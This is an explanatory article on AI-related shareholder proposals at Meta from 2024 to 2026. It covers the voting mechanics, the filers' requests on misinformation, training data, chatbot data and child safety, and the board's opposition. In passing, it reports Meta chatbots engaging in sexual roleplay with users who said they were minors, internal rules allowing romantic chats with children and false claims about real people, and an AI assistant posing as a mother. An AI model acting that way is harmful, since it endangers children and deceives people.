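# Shareholder Proposals on AI at Meta's Annual Meetings and the Board's Responses

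## How shareholder proposals work at Meta and who controls the vote

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and builds its own AI models, holds its annual meeting every May. Shareholders elect the directors, approve the choice of auditor, and vote on proposals from other shareholders. Since 2024, several proposals about AI have asked Meta to report on misinformation made or spread with generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video), the data it uses to train its models, and harm to children. The board opposed all of these proposals, and none passed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls about 61% of the votes, so no proposal can pass if he votes against it.

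A shareholder proposal is a request that a qualifying shareholder places on the company's ballot under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The company has to print the proposal and send it to shareholders with its own ballot items. The AI proposals at Meta are advisory, so the board could lawfully ignore them even if a majority voted in favor.

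### From filing to Form 8-K

A shareholder needs only a small stake in Meta to file a proposal. The SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, requires them to have held at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. At the $1.8 trillion market value that one filer cited in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), $2,000 buys about three Meta shares. Several shareholders may file together, as a lead filer and co-filers, but they cannot combine their holdings to reach the minimum. Each shareholder may submit one proposal per meeting and must offer times to discuss it with the company. The proposal can be at most 500 words, including the argument for it. Meta must receive proposals for the 2027 meeting by December 17, 2026.

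Filers phrase their proposals as requests because a company may exclude a proposal that is not a proper subject for shareholder action under the law of the state where the company is incorporated. A proposal that would bind the board can fail this test, but the SEC presumes that a recommendation passes it.

A company may also exclude a proposal that deals with its ordinary business operations, that it has already substantially implemented, that duplicates another on the same ballot, or that revives a subject that recently received too little support. The company has the burden of showing that one of these grounds applies. It must send its reasons to the SEC, with a copy to the filer, at least 80 days before it files the final proxy statement. Meta published that document in mid-April in both 2025 and 2026, so its deadline falls in late January.

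For many years, a company that wanted to omit a proposal would ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, which stated that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company did so. These letters are not binding (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but in practice they strongly influenced which proposals reached a vote.

The staff has now given up that role. In November 2025 it announced that for the 2025–26 season, which ran from October to September, it would answer only requests to exclude a proposal as improper under state law, and no company made one. A company that wanted a written response could still declare, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, and the staff would reply that it did not object, relying on the declaration alone. On August 14, 2026, in the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role*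 (2026), the staff stopped answering state-law requests and sending no-objection letters. Companies must still file their reasons for excluding a proposal.

A filer who thinks a company unlawfully excluded a proposal can sue, and some did in 2026. JD Supra's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* covers cases including a suit by New York State's comptroller against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club over a deforestation proposal, and one by the advocacy group As You Sow against the insurer Chubb over climate-related losses. Courts had rarely interpreted Rule 14a-8 before, because companies and filers generally deferred to SEC staff.

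If Meta does not exclude a proposal, it prints the text in the proxy statement, the document that lists the items on the ballot and asks shareholders for authority (a proxy) to cast their votes. The board's opposition statement appears below each proposal under the heading "Meta Board Response". The filer receives a copy of the opposition statement at least 30 days before Meta files the final proxy statement, and may complain to the SEC about anything materially false or misleading in the board's response. The April 2026 proxy statement contained ten shareholder proposals, and the board recommended a vote against all ten. If a shareholder signs and returns a proxy without marking a choice, the people holding it vote as the board recommends.

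Proposals are limited to 500 words, so some filers also send their fellow shareholders a letter, called an exempt solicitation, that urges them to vote a certain way without asking for their proxies. A shareholder with more than $5 million of the stock must file notice of such a letter with the SEC. SEC staff used to accept voluntary notices from smaller holders too, which put their letters in the SEC's public database. Goodwin's *SEC Staff Reverses Position on Voluntary Notices of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) explains that the staff ended this practice in January 2026. By then, small holders were sending the vast majority of notices. In guidance that JD Supra reprints, the staff objected that the practice appeared to be "primarily a means to generate publicity". Small filers could therefore put their letters in the database before Meta's 2024 and 2025 meetings, but not before the 2026 meeting.

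The filer or a representative must present the proposal at the meeting, which Meta holds online. If neither appears and they have no good cause, Meta may refuse that filer's proposals for the next two calendar years. Meta announces preliminary results that day and publishes the final counts in a Form 8-K, a notice to the SEC that it expects to file within four business days.

A proposal passes if the votes for it outnumber the votes against. Abstentions count toward the quorum but have no effect on the result. If a client gives no voting instructions, the broker holding the client's shares may not vote them on shareholder proposals. These broker non-votes also have no effect on the result.

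### Two classes of shares and the 31% ceiling

Meta has two classes of stock. Class A shares, which trade publicly, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of them. On April 1, 2026, Meta had about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares outstanding. Class B therefore made up a little over 13% of the shares but about 61% of the votes (3.42 billion of 5.62 billion).

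If every shareholder voted, everyone other than Zuckerberg could muster about 39%. They cannot get that far in practice, because many Class A shares go unvoted. According to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), 342.9 million Class B shares were present or represented at the 2025 meeting, worth 3.43 billion votes. The Class A shares present were worth 1.77 billion, but about 205 million votes were lost to broker non-votes, and a few more to abstentions. On the proposal about AI training data, that left 4.975 billion votes for and against. The most that outside shareholders could have achieved was:

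(4.975 − 3.429) ÷ 4.975 = 1.546 ÷ 4.975 ≈ 31%

That is the maximum for the official result, which is votes for divided by votes for and against, with each Class B share counted as ten votes. If every outside shareholder who voted on the AI data proposal had voted yes, it would still have lost by more than two to one. It needed about 2.49 billion votes to pass, and outside shareholders cast only 1.55 billion in total.

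The calculation assumes that all the Class B votes went against the proposal. Meta does not confirm this, since its Form 8-K does not break down the totals by class, and in 2026 the board opposed a proposal that asked for that breakdown. But the totals make the assumption very likely. The AI data proposal drew 4.48 billion votes against, so at least 2.93 billion of them must have come from Class B shares, even if every outside vote was also against. Nearly all Class B shares belong to one person, who has no obvious reason to divide his vote.

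Support among Meta's other shareholders is therefore about 3.2 times any official result. The AI data proposal received 9.9% in 2025, which corresponds to an outside vote of about 32%. The outside vote is the estimated support once the Class B votes are removed.

### How much support a proposal needs to return

A defeated proposal can be resubmitted the next year if it received enough support. Under the rule, the company may exclude a proposal if shareholders voted on "substantially the same subject matter" within the preceding five calendar years, the most recent vote took place within the preceding three, and support in that vote fell below a set threshold. The threshold rises with the number of votes in the five-year period. Because the rule applies to the subject, earlier votes still count when a different shareholder files a rewritten proposal.

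The SEC set the current thresholds in 2020. The table shows each current threshold, the outside vote needed to meet it at Meta, and the threshold it replaced. The outside vote figures use the 31% ceiling from 2025.

| Earlier votes on the subject | Official result needed at the latest vote | Outside vote needed at Meta | Threshold before the 2020 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | about 16% | 3% |
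| Two | 15% | about 48% | 6% |
| Three or more | 25% | about 80% | 10% |

The Congressional Research Service's *SEC’s September 2020 Rule Toughens Resubmission of Shareholder Proposals* includes one argument for raising the thresholds, which was that under the old ones a proposal could return to the ballot even if 90% or more of voting shareholders opposed it. That worry is reasonable when the 90% are many different investors. At Meta, 69% of the votes cast belong almost entirely to one man, so a threshold meant to block proposals with very little support can also block one that nearly half of the other voters support. After three votes, even a proposal with 75% of the outside vote would fall short of the 25% of total votes it needs. Only one of the nine shareholder proposals in 2025, a request to end the dual-class structure itself, cleared 25%.

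The AI data proposal, which asks Meta to report on the risks of using outside data improperly in building and running its AI, shows how the thresholds work. It won 9.9% in 2025, above the 5% required after a first vote, so it could return in 2026. The 2026 request was worded like the 2025 one recorded in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. It received 503.7 million votes for and 4,446.9 million against, according to the copy of Meta's 2026 Form 8-K at Boardroom Alpha. That works out at 10.2%, slightly more than in 2025 but below the 15% required after a second vote.

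Meta may now exclude the proposal because it has had two votes in the past five years and the latest, at 10.2%, was below 15%. It missed that threshold by about 239 million votes, more than the 158 million shares that BlackRock, the largest outside holder in Meta's 2026 ownership table, had reported owning. On a plain reading of the time limits, this exclusion covers the 2027, 2028 and 2029 meetings and lapses in 2030. The 10.2% vote would have been enough under the thresholds in force before the 2020 change.

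Exclusion is optional, but if Meta chooses it, the company must still file its reasons with the SEC. A filer would find the arithmetic hard to dispute but could contest the meaning of "substantially the same subject matter". The 2026 ballot also carried a proposal for a data protection assessment of Meta's generative AI chatbots, and a new request might fall between the two proposals. Because the SEC's staff no longer answers such filings, Meta would decide first whether the request is new, and a court would review that decision only if the filer sued.

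### The proposal to abolish the rule

These calculations matter only while Rule 14a-8 exists. On September 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind it and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. Its main argument is that Congress never gave it the authority to decide which questions shareholders may vote on. It also argues, in the fact sheet for *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), that a federal rule has kept states from developing their own. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, SEC Chairman Atkins (2026) denied that the SEC was trying to silence shareholders, arguing that the rescission would not eliminate the concept of shareholder proposals.

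Meta's bylaws already let a shareholder bring a proposal to the meeting by giving notice, which for the 2027 meeting must be given between January 27 and February 26. But Rule 14a-8 gets a proposal into Meta's own proxy statement, and no US state currently requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Without the rule, a filer might have to prepare and send out separate proxy materials to solicit votes. Few people would pay for that at Meta, where an opponent of the board is certain to lose. The SEC has also proposed to abolish notices of exempt solicitation for both large and small holders.

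Critics also object to the SEC's accounting. The shareholder activist McRitchie (2026) notes in *Lobby Day* that the SEC estimates savings of about $39.6 million a year across all companies, roughly $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. He wants Congress to press for the current rule to govern proposals already submitted. Public comments closed on November 20, and the SEC could take its final vote before the 2027 season. Meta's filing deadline of December 17 may well come before that vote, so investors may have to submit proposals without knowing whether the rule will still be in force when Meta prints its next proxy statement.

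## What the filers asked Meta to report, and why

The investors behind these proposals had little in common politically. An activist investment firm worried about false content during elections, a conservative group objected to how Meta gathers training data, and Catholic and Episcopal organizations wanted evidence that children were becoming safer on Meta's platforms. The table lists nine of their proposals by year and ballot number.

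| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation from generative AI | 6 | – | – |
| Data used to build AI | – | 11 | 3 |
| AI-targeted advertising | 10 | – | – |
| Data from chatbot conversations | – | – | 11 |
| Child safety targets and metrics | 11 | 9 | – |
| Deepfakes in child exploitation | – | 10 | – |
| Child safety and executive pay | – | – | 10 |

### Misinformation and the 2024 elections

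Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, was the lead filer of Proposal 6 in 2024, on behalf of the shareholder John B. Alexander. Meta listed two co-filers: Mary Hawkins and the non-profit Open MIC, which represented the Marguerite Casey Foundation and the Woodcock Foundation. Open MIC's press release *Shareholders Prepare to Vote on Handling of Generative AI* (2024) also names the campaign group Ekō as a co-filer. Ekō may have been acting for Hawkins, the only co-filer listed without an organization.

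The filers asked for a report within a year of the meeting, with annual updates, on Meta's role in misinformation and disinformation that people make or spread with generative AI. It was to cover:

- the risks to Meta's operations and finances, and to public welfare
- the steps Meta plans to take to remedy the harm
- how Meta will measure whether those steps work

Meta could leave proprietary or legally privileged information out of the report and keep its cost reasonable. The filers cared most about measurement. Open MIC complained that neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported how well it kept its promises about AI. Investors can read in a written policy what Meta intends to remove, but they also need to know how much of it Meta misses.

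The filers saw two ways Meta could cause harm. Its own chatbots and advertising tools could produce false material, and Meta had acknowledged that they could "generate fictional responses". Its platforms could also spread false material that people had made with other companies' tools. On the second risk, the filers cited Meta's record before generative AI: the Russian disinformation campaign around the 2016 US election, the false narratives that preceded the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and posts questioning Brazil's 2022 election. The United States, India, Mexico and Russia were all due to vote in 2024, and the filers expected generative AI to make the problem worse.

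They also argued that content from Meta's own tools carried a new legal risk. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American internet platforms from liability for what their users post. The filers said it was unlikely to protect Meta when the company's own technology produces the content, as when its chatbot invents a damaging story about someone. They attributed this view to unnamed "legal experts" and cited no court ruling. The argument covers only part of their subject, because a fake video that a user makes elsewhere and posts on Facebook is still third-party content.

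In November 2023, Meta split up the team responsible for understanding and preventing harm from its AI. The filers took this as a sign that Meta was putting new products ahead of safety. A reorganization is weak evidence of that, since the same people can do the same work inside product teams. The board also said that a cross-disciplinary team still supported Meta's responsible AI efforts. But outsiders had no figures to check either account against.

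Arjuna set out its case in more detail in an exempt solicitation in April 2024. Some of its examples concerned Meta's own products, including an AI assistant that posed as a mother in a private Facebook group. Others concerned material that had spread on Meta's platforms, such as a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. Arjuna also pointed out that Meta's quarterly enforcement reports covered several kinds of banned content but did not assess how well the company moderated misinformation. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, had recommended publishing quarterly figures on this. Meta had not done so, saying that the work was intricate and needed substantial resources.

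Arjuna had another reason for including public welfare in the request. Most large investors, such as pension funds and index funds, own shares in hundreds of companies. If misinformation destabilizes a country's politics or economy, these investors can lose more on their other holdings than they gain from Meta. The argument applies much less to Zuckerberg, whose wealth is mostly in Meta stock.

The proposal was part of a wider campaign. *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Arjuna led similar proposals at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. Krist Novoselic, Nirvana's former bassist, presented the Microsoft proposal in December 2023, and it won 21% of the vote. Microsoft later published a Responsible AI Transparency Report that, according to Open MIC, met some of the filers' requests. Open MIC cited this as evidence that a losing vote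 can still change a company's behavior, though the timing does not prove that the vote led to the report.

At Meta the filers also won the support of ISS, an influential firm that advises institutional investors on how to vote. Open MIC quotes ISS as saying that more disclosure on AI misinformation "would be beneficial for shareholders". ISS noted that the European Commission was already asking Meta for more information on how it was reducing the risks of generative AI. Meta might therefore have already started some of the work of preparing a report.

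### Ekō's test of political ads in India

Six days before the 2024 meeting, Ekō sent shareholders evidence from a test it had run during India's general election. Meta had promised to prioritize finding and removing AI-generated content that broke its rules there. Researchers working with India Civil Watch International submitted 22 political ads to see whether Meta would approve them (Ekō, *A message to META investors*, 2024).

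The ads were in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada. Each paired inflammatory text with an image made with a widely used image generator (Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E). The researchers set up Facebook accounts and placed the ads from outside India, some of them during the "silence period" around voting. Meta approved 14 of the 22 ads (64%), each within 24 hours. The researchers withdrew the ads before any users saw them.

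One approved ad claimed that Muslims had attacked a Hindu temple and said that Muslims must be burned. Another called for the execution of a prominent lawmaker. Two claimed that voting machines were being destroyed and called for a violent uprising. According to Ekō, all 14 broke Meta's rules on hate speech, bullying, misinformation or incitement.

This is strong evidence that Meta's ad review failed, because it missed explicit calls for violence in an election Meta had promised to protect. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the researchers submitted no matching ads with ordinary photographs to test whether the AI images made the ads harder to catch. Meta should have rejected text calling for people to be burned, whatever image came with it. All the images came from other companies' tools, so the test did not address the filers' other worry, that Meta's own AI would produce false content.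 A sample of 22 deliberately extreme ads also cannot show how often Meta approves such material in general.

Even so, the test gave investors the kind of figure they had asked Meta for. Meta could run similar tests on a much larger scale, with proper comparisons, and publish the failure rate.

No proposal on AI misinformation was on the ballot the following year. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025), an analysis by another voting adviser, lists all nine shareholder proposals at the 2025 meeting but doesn't explain the absence, and neither Meta nor the filers have clearly explained it in public. Arjuna and its partners may have chosen not to refile or may have withdrawn a proposal after talks with the company, or Meta may have excluded one.

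### The data that goes into Meta's AI

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative watchdog group, filed Proposal 11 in 2025. Its request followed Arjuna's almost clause by clause, but concerned "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing, training and deploying AI instead of misinformation. NLPC asked for a report within a year, updated annually, on the risks to Meta's operations, its finances and public welfare, the steps Meta takes to reduce those risks, and how it measures whether those steps work.

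While Arjuna focused on the output of AI systems, NLPC was concerned with the data used to build them. Developers need huge amounts of data, and NLPC feared that once they had used up what was freely available online, they would turn to unethical or illegal sources. It thought Meta was especially exposed to this risk. Its proposal, available in the database of the investor network PRI, argued that Meta gives away its main AI models and profits by using them to get more value from its data. Meta had boasted of access to hundreds of billions of publicly shared images, a collection it believed was larger than Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

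NLPC's main objection was about consent. Luke Perlot, who presented the proposal, told the meeting that people use Meta's platforms to share memories with friends and do not expect to supply material for commercial AI. In NLPC's transcript (2025), he said that a rewritten privacy policy let Meta feed personal images, videos and text into its models without explicit consent. He also warned that private chats with Meta's assistant could resurface in unexpected ways.

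Perlot's case was largely commercial. He argued that customers don't trust companies with their data and that companies that lead on privacy gain a lasting advantage. NLPC wanted Meta to use privacy to set itself apart from Microsoft and Alphabet. An investor could easily support NLPC's proposal and oppose Arjuna's, or the reverse, because Arjuna's would probably mean more moderation of what people post, while NLPC's would limit what data Meta may take from them.

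NLPC's proposal had two weaknesses. Its evidence relied heavily on a record €1.2 billion fine from European regulators. The fine shows that Meta has mishandled data at great cost, which is relevant to whether investors should trust it, but it was for unlawful transfers of personal data and had nothing to do with training AI. The wording of NLPC's request was also unclear. It concerned "external data", which normally means data from outside the company, yet most of NLPC's examples involved posts and personal information that Meta already held. Meta could therefore have published a report that covered only data it buys or collects from the web and left out the users NLPC said it wanted to protect.

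Before the 2025 vote, NLPC also sent shareholders a reply to the board's opposition statement. The request for a report on AI data appeared again in 2026 as Proposal 3.

Proposal 10 in 2024 asked for an independent human rights assessment of the AI that Meta uses to target advertising. The filers were Mercy Investment Services, which manages money for the Sisters of Mercy, a Catholic order, and the Canadian fund manager NEI Investments. They argued that targeting algorithms can discriminate, since they decide who sees an ad for a job or a home, and that tighter laws could threaten advertising income, which made up more than 98% of Meta's revenue in 2022. Meta already had to report on its systems in the European Union under the Digital Services Act, a law regulating online platforms, and the filers thought that extending this work to the rest of the world would be fairly easy.

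In 2026 Mercy filed another proposal, Proposal 11, about conversations with Meta's chatbots, with Storebrand Asset Management and Dana Investment Advisors as co-filers. In October 2025 Meta had announced that from December 16 it would use people's interactions with its AI, by voice or text, to personalize the ads and other content they saw. The filers asked the board to oversee a data protection impact assessment, which examines how a particular use of personal data could harm people and how to reduce that harm. They also wanted Meta to explain how users could opt out.

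People may tell a chatbot about their health, relationships or beliefs in more detail than they would post publicly. In the text Meta printed, the filers said that users could adjust the ads they saw but could not fully opt out of the collection of this data. The board replied that Meta does not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to show people ads. That addresses part of the concern, but it does not let users stop the collection. This was the easiest of the data proposals to act on because it concerned a single announced practice with a known start date.

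### Children

Proxy Impact, a firm that represents investors in talks with companies and in shareholder votes, has campaigned on child safety at Meta and other technology companies since 2019, according to its *Investors will vote on child safety resolution at Meta’s Annual General Meeting*. In 2024 it was the lead filer of Proposal 11, on behalf of two family trusts. Its seven co-filers included Catholic orders, Catholic health systems and the missionary society of the Episcopal Church.

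They asked the board to adopt targets and publish an annual report with numbers showing whether Meta had reduced harm to children. The 2025 version again asked for targets and metrics but no longer called for a report every year. Neither version mentioned generative AI. The filers were concerned with sexual exploitation, bullying, addictive design and effects on mental health across Meta's platforms. AI was relevant mainly because the recommendation algorithms had, according to press investigations, guided pedophiles to sellers of abuse material.

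The filers argued that Meta kept announcing safety tools without showing whether they worked. *Child Safety and Harm Reduction Report* (2025), the text of the second proposal, includes one of the few figures available: nearly 31 million of the roughly 36 million reports of online child sexual abuse material in 2023 came from Meta's platforms.

That number is hard to interpret, since a company that searches more thoroughly will find and report more abuse. Proxy Impact treated both a rise and a fall as bad news in a later letter to shareholders, *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026). It cited the near doubling of Meta's reports between 2019 and 2023 as a sign of the problem, then objected that reports fell by 6.9 million after Meta began encrypting more of its messages, which makes abuse harder to detect. Both readings may be right,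 but if so, investors cannot tell from the number of reports whether children are safer. This strengthens the case for better measures, although the filers did not specify which ones Meta should use.

In 2025, a different shareholder filed Proposal 10, on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos made with AI. The filer asked Meta for a public report on how it uses deepfake-detection software to combat child exploitation, in a request reproduced in PRI's *Report on risks of deepfakes in online child exploitation at Meta*. The filer praised Meta for labeling political content made with AI and argued that it should take at least as much care over child abuse.

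The filer cited a 2024 study by the child protection group Thorn and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It found that Instagram and Facebook were the two sites most often named in threats to share a victim's sexual images, known as sextortion. These findings covered all sextortion. The filer predicted that deepfakes would make it worse but gave no figures for how often they were already involved. The request was also narrower than Arjuna's or NLPC's, because Meta could have satisfied it by describing its detection software without reporting how many deepfakes the software missed.

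By 2026 Proxy Impact had more direct evidence about AI. Its letter cited an April 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexually explicit roleplay, including with reporters who identified themselves as minors. Proxy Impact said that Meta had loosened their safeguards to attract more use and that Zuckerberg had overruled staff who objected. It also noted that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 1.5 million reports of child sexual exploitation involving generative AI in 2025, up from 4,700 in 2023. Those totals are not specific to Meta.

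Proposal 10 of 2026 asked the board's compensation committee to study whether it could link senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. The filers, who together held over $800 million of Meta stock, argued that harm to children had become a financial problem. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety, and a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million after finding Meta and YouTube negligent. These are small sums for a company with annual revenue above $160 billion. Proxy Impact was more worried about what might follow, because more than 2,400 similar cases were pending and a Delaware court had ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend such claims.

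The board said its bonus plan already took account of "progress on societal issues". Proxy Impact answered that the plan contained no specific, measurable condition on child safety, so executives could receive a full bonus whatever happened to children on the platforms.

Linking bonuses to child safety would not affect Zuckerberg, however, because he takes a $1 salary with no bonus and no new stock awards. Proxy Impact presented this as a gap in Meta's governance, but it also limits the proposal. Even if the committee gave him a bonus tied to child safety, it would be trivial next to the value of his Meta shares. The proposal could change the incentives of the executives who report to him but would hardly change his own, even though Proxy Impact says he was the one who overruled the staff who objected.

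## Why the board opposed the reports, and whether its reasons held up

The board gave nearly the same answer to every request. It said that Meta already had policies on the subject, published information about them and had directors overseeing the risk, so the report was "unnecessary and would not provide additional benefit to our shareholders". Meta used that wording in its 2024 responses on misinformation and child safety and in its 2026 responses on AI data and chatbots.

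The board's argument is reasonable if Meta's website already held what investors need. Another report would then add little and would take staff time to prepare. Directors can also question managers and see internal figures that shareholders cannot.

### The board's case

On misinformation, the board began with Meta's five pillars of Responsible AI, published in 2021: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. It then argued that Meta's content rules apply to everything people post, whether or not AI produced it, and that the important thing is to catch harmful content. That is a good objection to a report limited to AI, since a lie about where to vote can do as much damage in a typed post as in an AI-generated video.

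The board also listed practical measures. More than 90 fact-checking partners around the world reviewed viral claims in over 60 languages, and Meta labeled the content they debunked. Meta added visible markers, invisible watermarks and identifying file data to photorealistic images made with its own AI. It was working with other companies on shared signals so that it could label images from their tools too. It would require people to disclose realistic AI video or audio when they posted it, and since January 2024 it had required advertisers to do the same in certain political ads. Its researchers were developing Stable Signature, a watermark that an image generator adds as it creates the picture, so that users of an open-source model cannot simply switch it off.

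As for disclosure, the board cited "system cards" that explain how Meta's AI systems choose what people see, a quarterly list of the most viewed content on Facebook in the United States, and updates from the Oversight Board. It also cited Meta's quarterly Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which give figures on the banned content Meta finds.

The board's 2024 response on child safety also relied on those enforcement reports and gave more figures. Meta had built more than 30 tools for teenagers and their families. In August 2023, it disabled over 500,000 accounts for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and between 2020 and 2023 its teams disrupted 37 abusive networks. It checked accounts for more than 60 signs of suspicious behavior and automatically removed over 90,000 accounts in the last five months of 2023.

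On targeted advertising, the board could point to a company-wide assessment that Meta's human rights team had carried out in 2022 and 2023. It identified eight major risks and dealt with ad targeting under privacy. But Mercy and NEI had asked for an independent assessment, and Meta's own staff led this one. It also examined inherent risks, which normally means the risks before safeguards, so it could not show whether Meta's safeguards worked.

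When NLPC's request on AI data came up for the second time, in 2026, Meta said it trains its models on publicly available information, licensed data and material from its own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's chats with its AI. It said it does not use private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI. The board said that Meta reviews the privacy risks of new products internally and that the audit and privacy committee oversees its use of data. The board no longer mentioned the five pillars, although privacy was one of them.

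### What the filers requested and what Meta published

The table divides what the board cited in its 2024 and 2026 opposition statements into descriptions of policy and measurements of results.

| Request | Descriptions cited | Measurements cited |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (2024): risks, remedies and how well they work | Principles, content rules, fact-checking, labels, watermarks | Enforcement figures on fake accounts; most viewed US content |
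| Child safety (2024, 2025): targets, and metrics showing whether harm has fallen | Teen settings, parental controls, age checks | Accounts and content removed |
| Ad targeting (2024): independent human rights assessment | Internal assessment, limits on targeting, ad controls | None |
| AI data (2025, 2026): risks, safeguards and how well they work | Data sources, privacy settings, internal reviews | None |
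| Chatbot data (2026): impact assessment and opt-out procedures | Announcement, ad controls, excluded topics | None |

Meta had published a good deal about its policies, as the board said. But most of the filers wanted to know whether the policies worked, so the board was wrong to say that investors already had what they had asked for.

The figures on fake accounts and the list of popular posts do not show investors how much false AI content Meta misses. The list covers only the United States, while the filers were also worried about elections elsewhere. Some of the measures the board described were still plans. Meta expected to start labeling images from other companies' tools "in the coming months", when several of that year's elections would already be over.

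On child safety, the number of accounts removed measures Meta's enforcement but not how many children are harmed. The board reported that Meta had acted on 135% more child exploitation content in the third quarter of 2023, and credited better detection and the disruption of abusive networks. An increase in abuse on the platforms could also have raised the number.

In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court later found that the enforcement reports did not sufficiently disclose the risks Meta's platforms pose to young users. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, had testified that the reports assess Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. The judge also noted that Meta's home page has no direct link to the part of its website that holds the reports. The missing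 link matters more to a teenager signing up for Instagram than to an institutional investor, who can find the reports easily, but Lubin's criticism applies to both because the investor reads the same figures.

The trial evidence also showed that Meta could measure harm more directly when it wanted to. According to an internal presentation from August 2022, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. A 2019 document reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children to abuse them. Proxy Impact wanted roughly this kind of figure. These figures are imperfect, and the 2019 one is old, but they make it hard to argue that Meta could not produce useful metrics.

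The board's answers on AI data addressed some of NLPC's questions but were unlikely to reassure it. Meta said that in Europe it relies on "legitimate interests" to train on personal information in public and licensed data. European law allows a company to use this basis without getting consent, and the lack of consent was NLPC's main complaint. The exception for private messages means that one person in a chat can give Meta what another wrote. The board cited no findings from Meta's internal reviews, so investors could not tell how large the risks were or how much the safeguards reduced them.

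Those reviews also weaken the board's case against the chatbot proposal. If Meta already assesses the privacy risks of every new practice, it had probably done much of the work Mercy wanted and could have published a version at little cost, leaving out confidential details.

The 2025 request on deepfakes was easier to meet. In 2024 the board had already described Meta's watermarks, its work on automatic detection and its part in an industry contest to improve deepfake detection, but it presented them as defenses against misinformation. Watermarks are less useful against child abuse images, because someone making illegal images has a strong reason to choose a tool that does not add watermarks.

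### The end of US fact-checking

On January 7, 2025, just over seven months after shareholders voted on the misinformation proposal, Meta announced it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. It switched to Community Notes, a system like the one on X in which users write corrections and other users rate them. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers were too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Meta also argued its moderation had suppressed too much legitimate speech.

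Meta loosened other content rules at the same time. In April 2025 its Oversight Board criticized the company for making the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not disclosing what human rights checks, if any, it had done first. NorthStar Asset Management quoted this criticism in its 2026 proposal for equal voting rights.

Meta also changed how it enforced its rules. In 2024 the board said that Meta's AI tools removed some banned content before anyone reported it. By 2026 Meta was focusing its own searches on illegal and serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and scams, and generally waited for users to report other violations.

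Meta did have the fact-checkers in 2024, so none of this makes the board's statement that year false, and a company should be free to drop a program it thinks is failing. The change also doesn't show that misinformation got worse, since Community Notes may work better. But the board had presented the network as a reason investors didn't need a report, and in the United States that reason lasted less than a year. The filers had asked for annual updates and a way to measure results. Investors could have judged the change for themselves if they had comparable figures for the two systems. Instead, they had the board's 2024 assurance that fact-checking was a strength and Zuckerberg's 2025 assurance that it had failed.

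### Meta's chatbot rules for children

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set rules for what its chatbots could say. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also allowed a chatbot to write false claims about a real person as long as it said the claims were untrue.

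Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that the passages about children were mistaken and contradicted its policies, which ban content that sexualizes children. It also said that it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

This damages the board's argument more than an ordinary enforcement failure would, because the written rules permitted the behavior. The existence of a policy was therefore no assurance that children were safe. The provision on false claims is also relevant to Arjuna's 2024 proposal, which covered misinformation from Meta's own tools. Meta apparently considered a disclaimer enough protection, although people can easily copy a false story without the disclaimer.

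It is much less clear that the reports would have exposed Meta's chatbot guidelines. Proxy Impact's 2024 and 2025 proposals asked for numbers on harm to children, which Meta could have supplied without publishing any of the guidelines. Arjuna's broader risk assessment might have led managers to reread the guidelines, but that is speculation. In 2026 the board said that its audit and privacy committee was actively engaged on generative AI and young people's well-being. It did not mention the guidelines in its responses to the child-safety and chatbot proposals.

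### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of misleading the public about the dangers its platforms posed to children. The jury trial ran from February 2 to March 24, 2026. Jurors considered specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg and other executives, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports that Meta's lawyers argued the company continuously improves safety and addresses compulsive use without infringing on free speech.

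The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them if it had. The jurors found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

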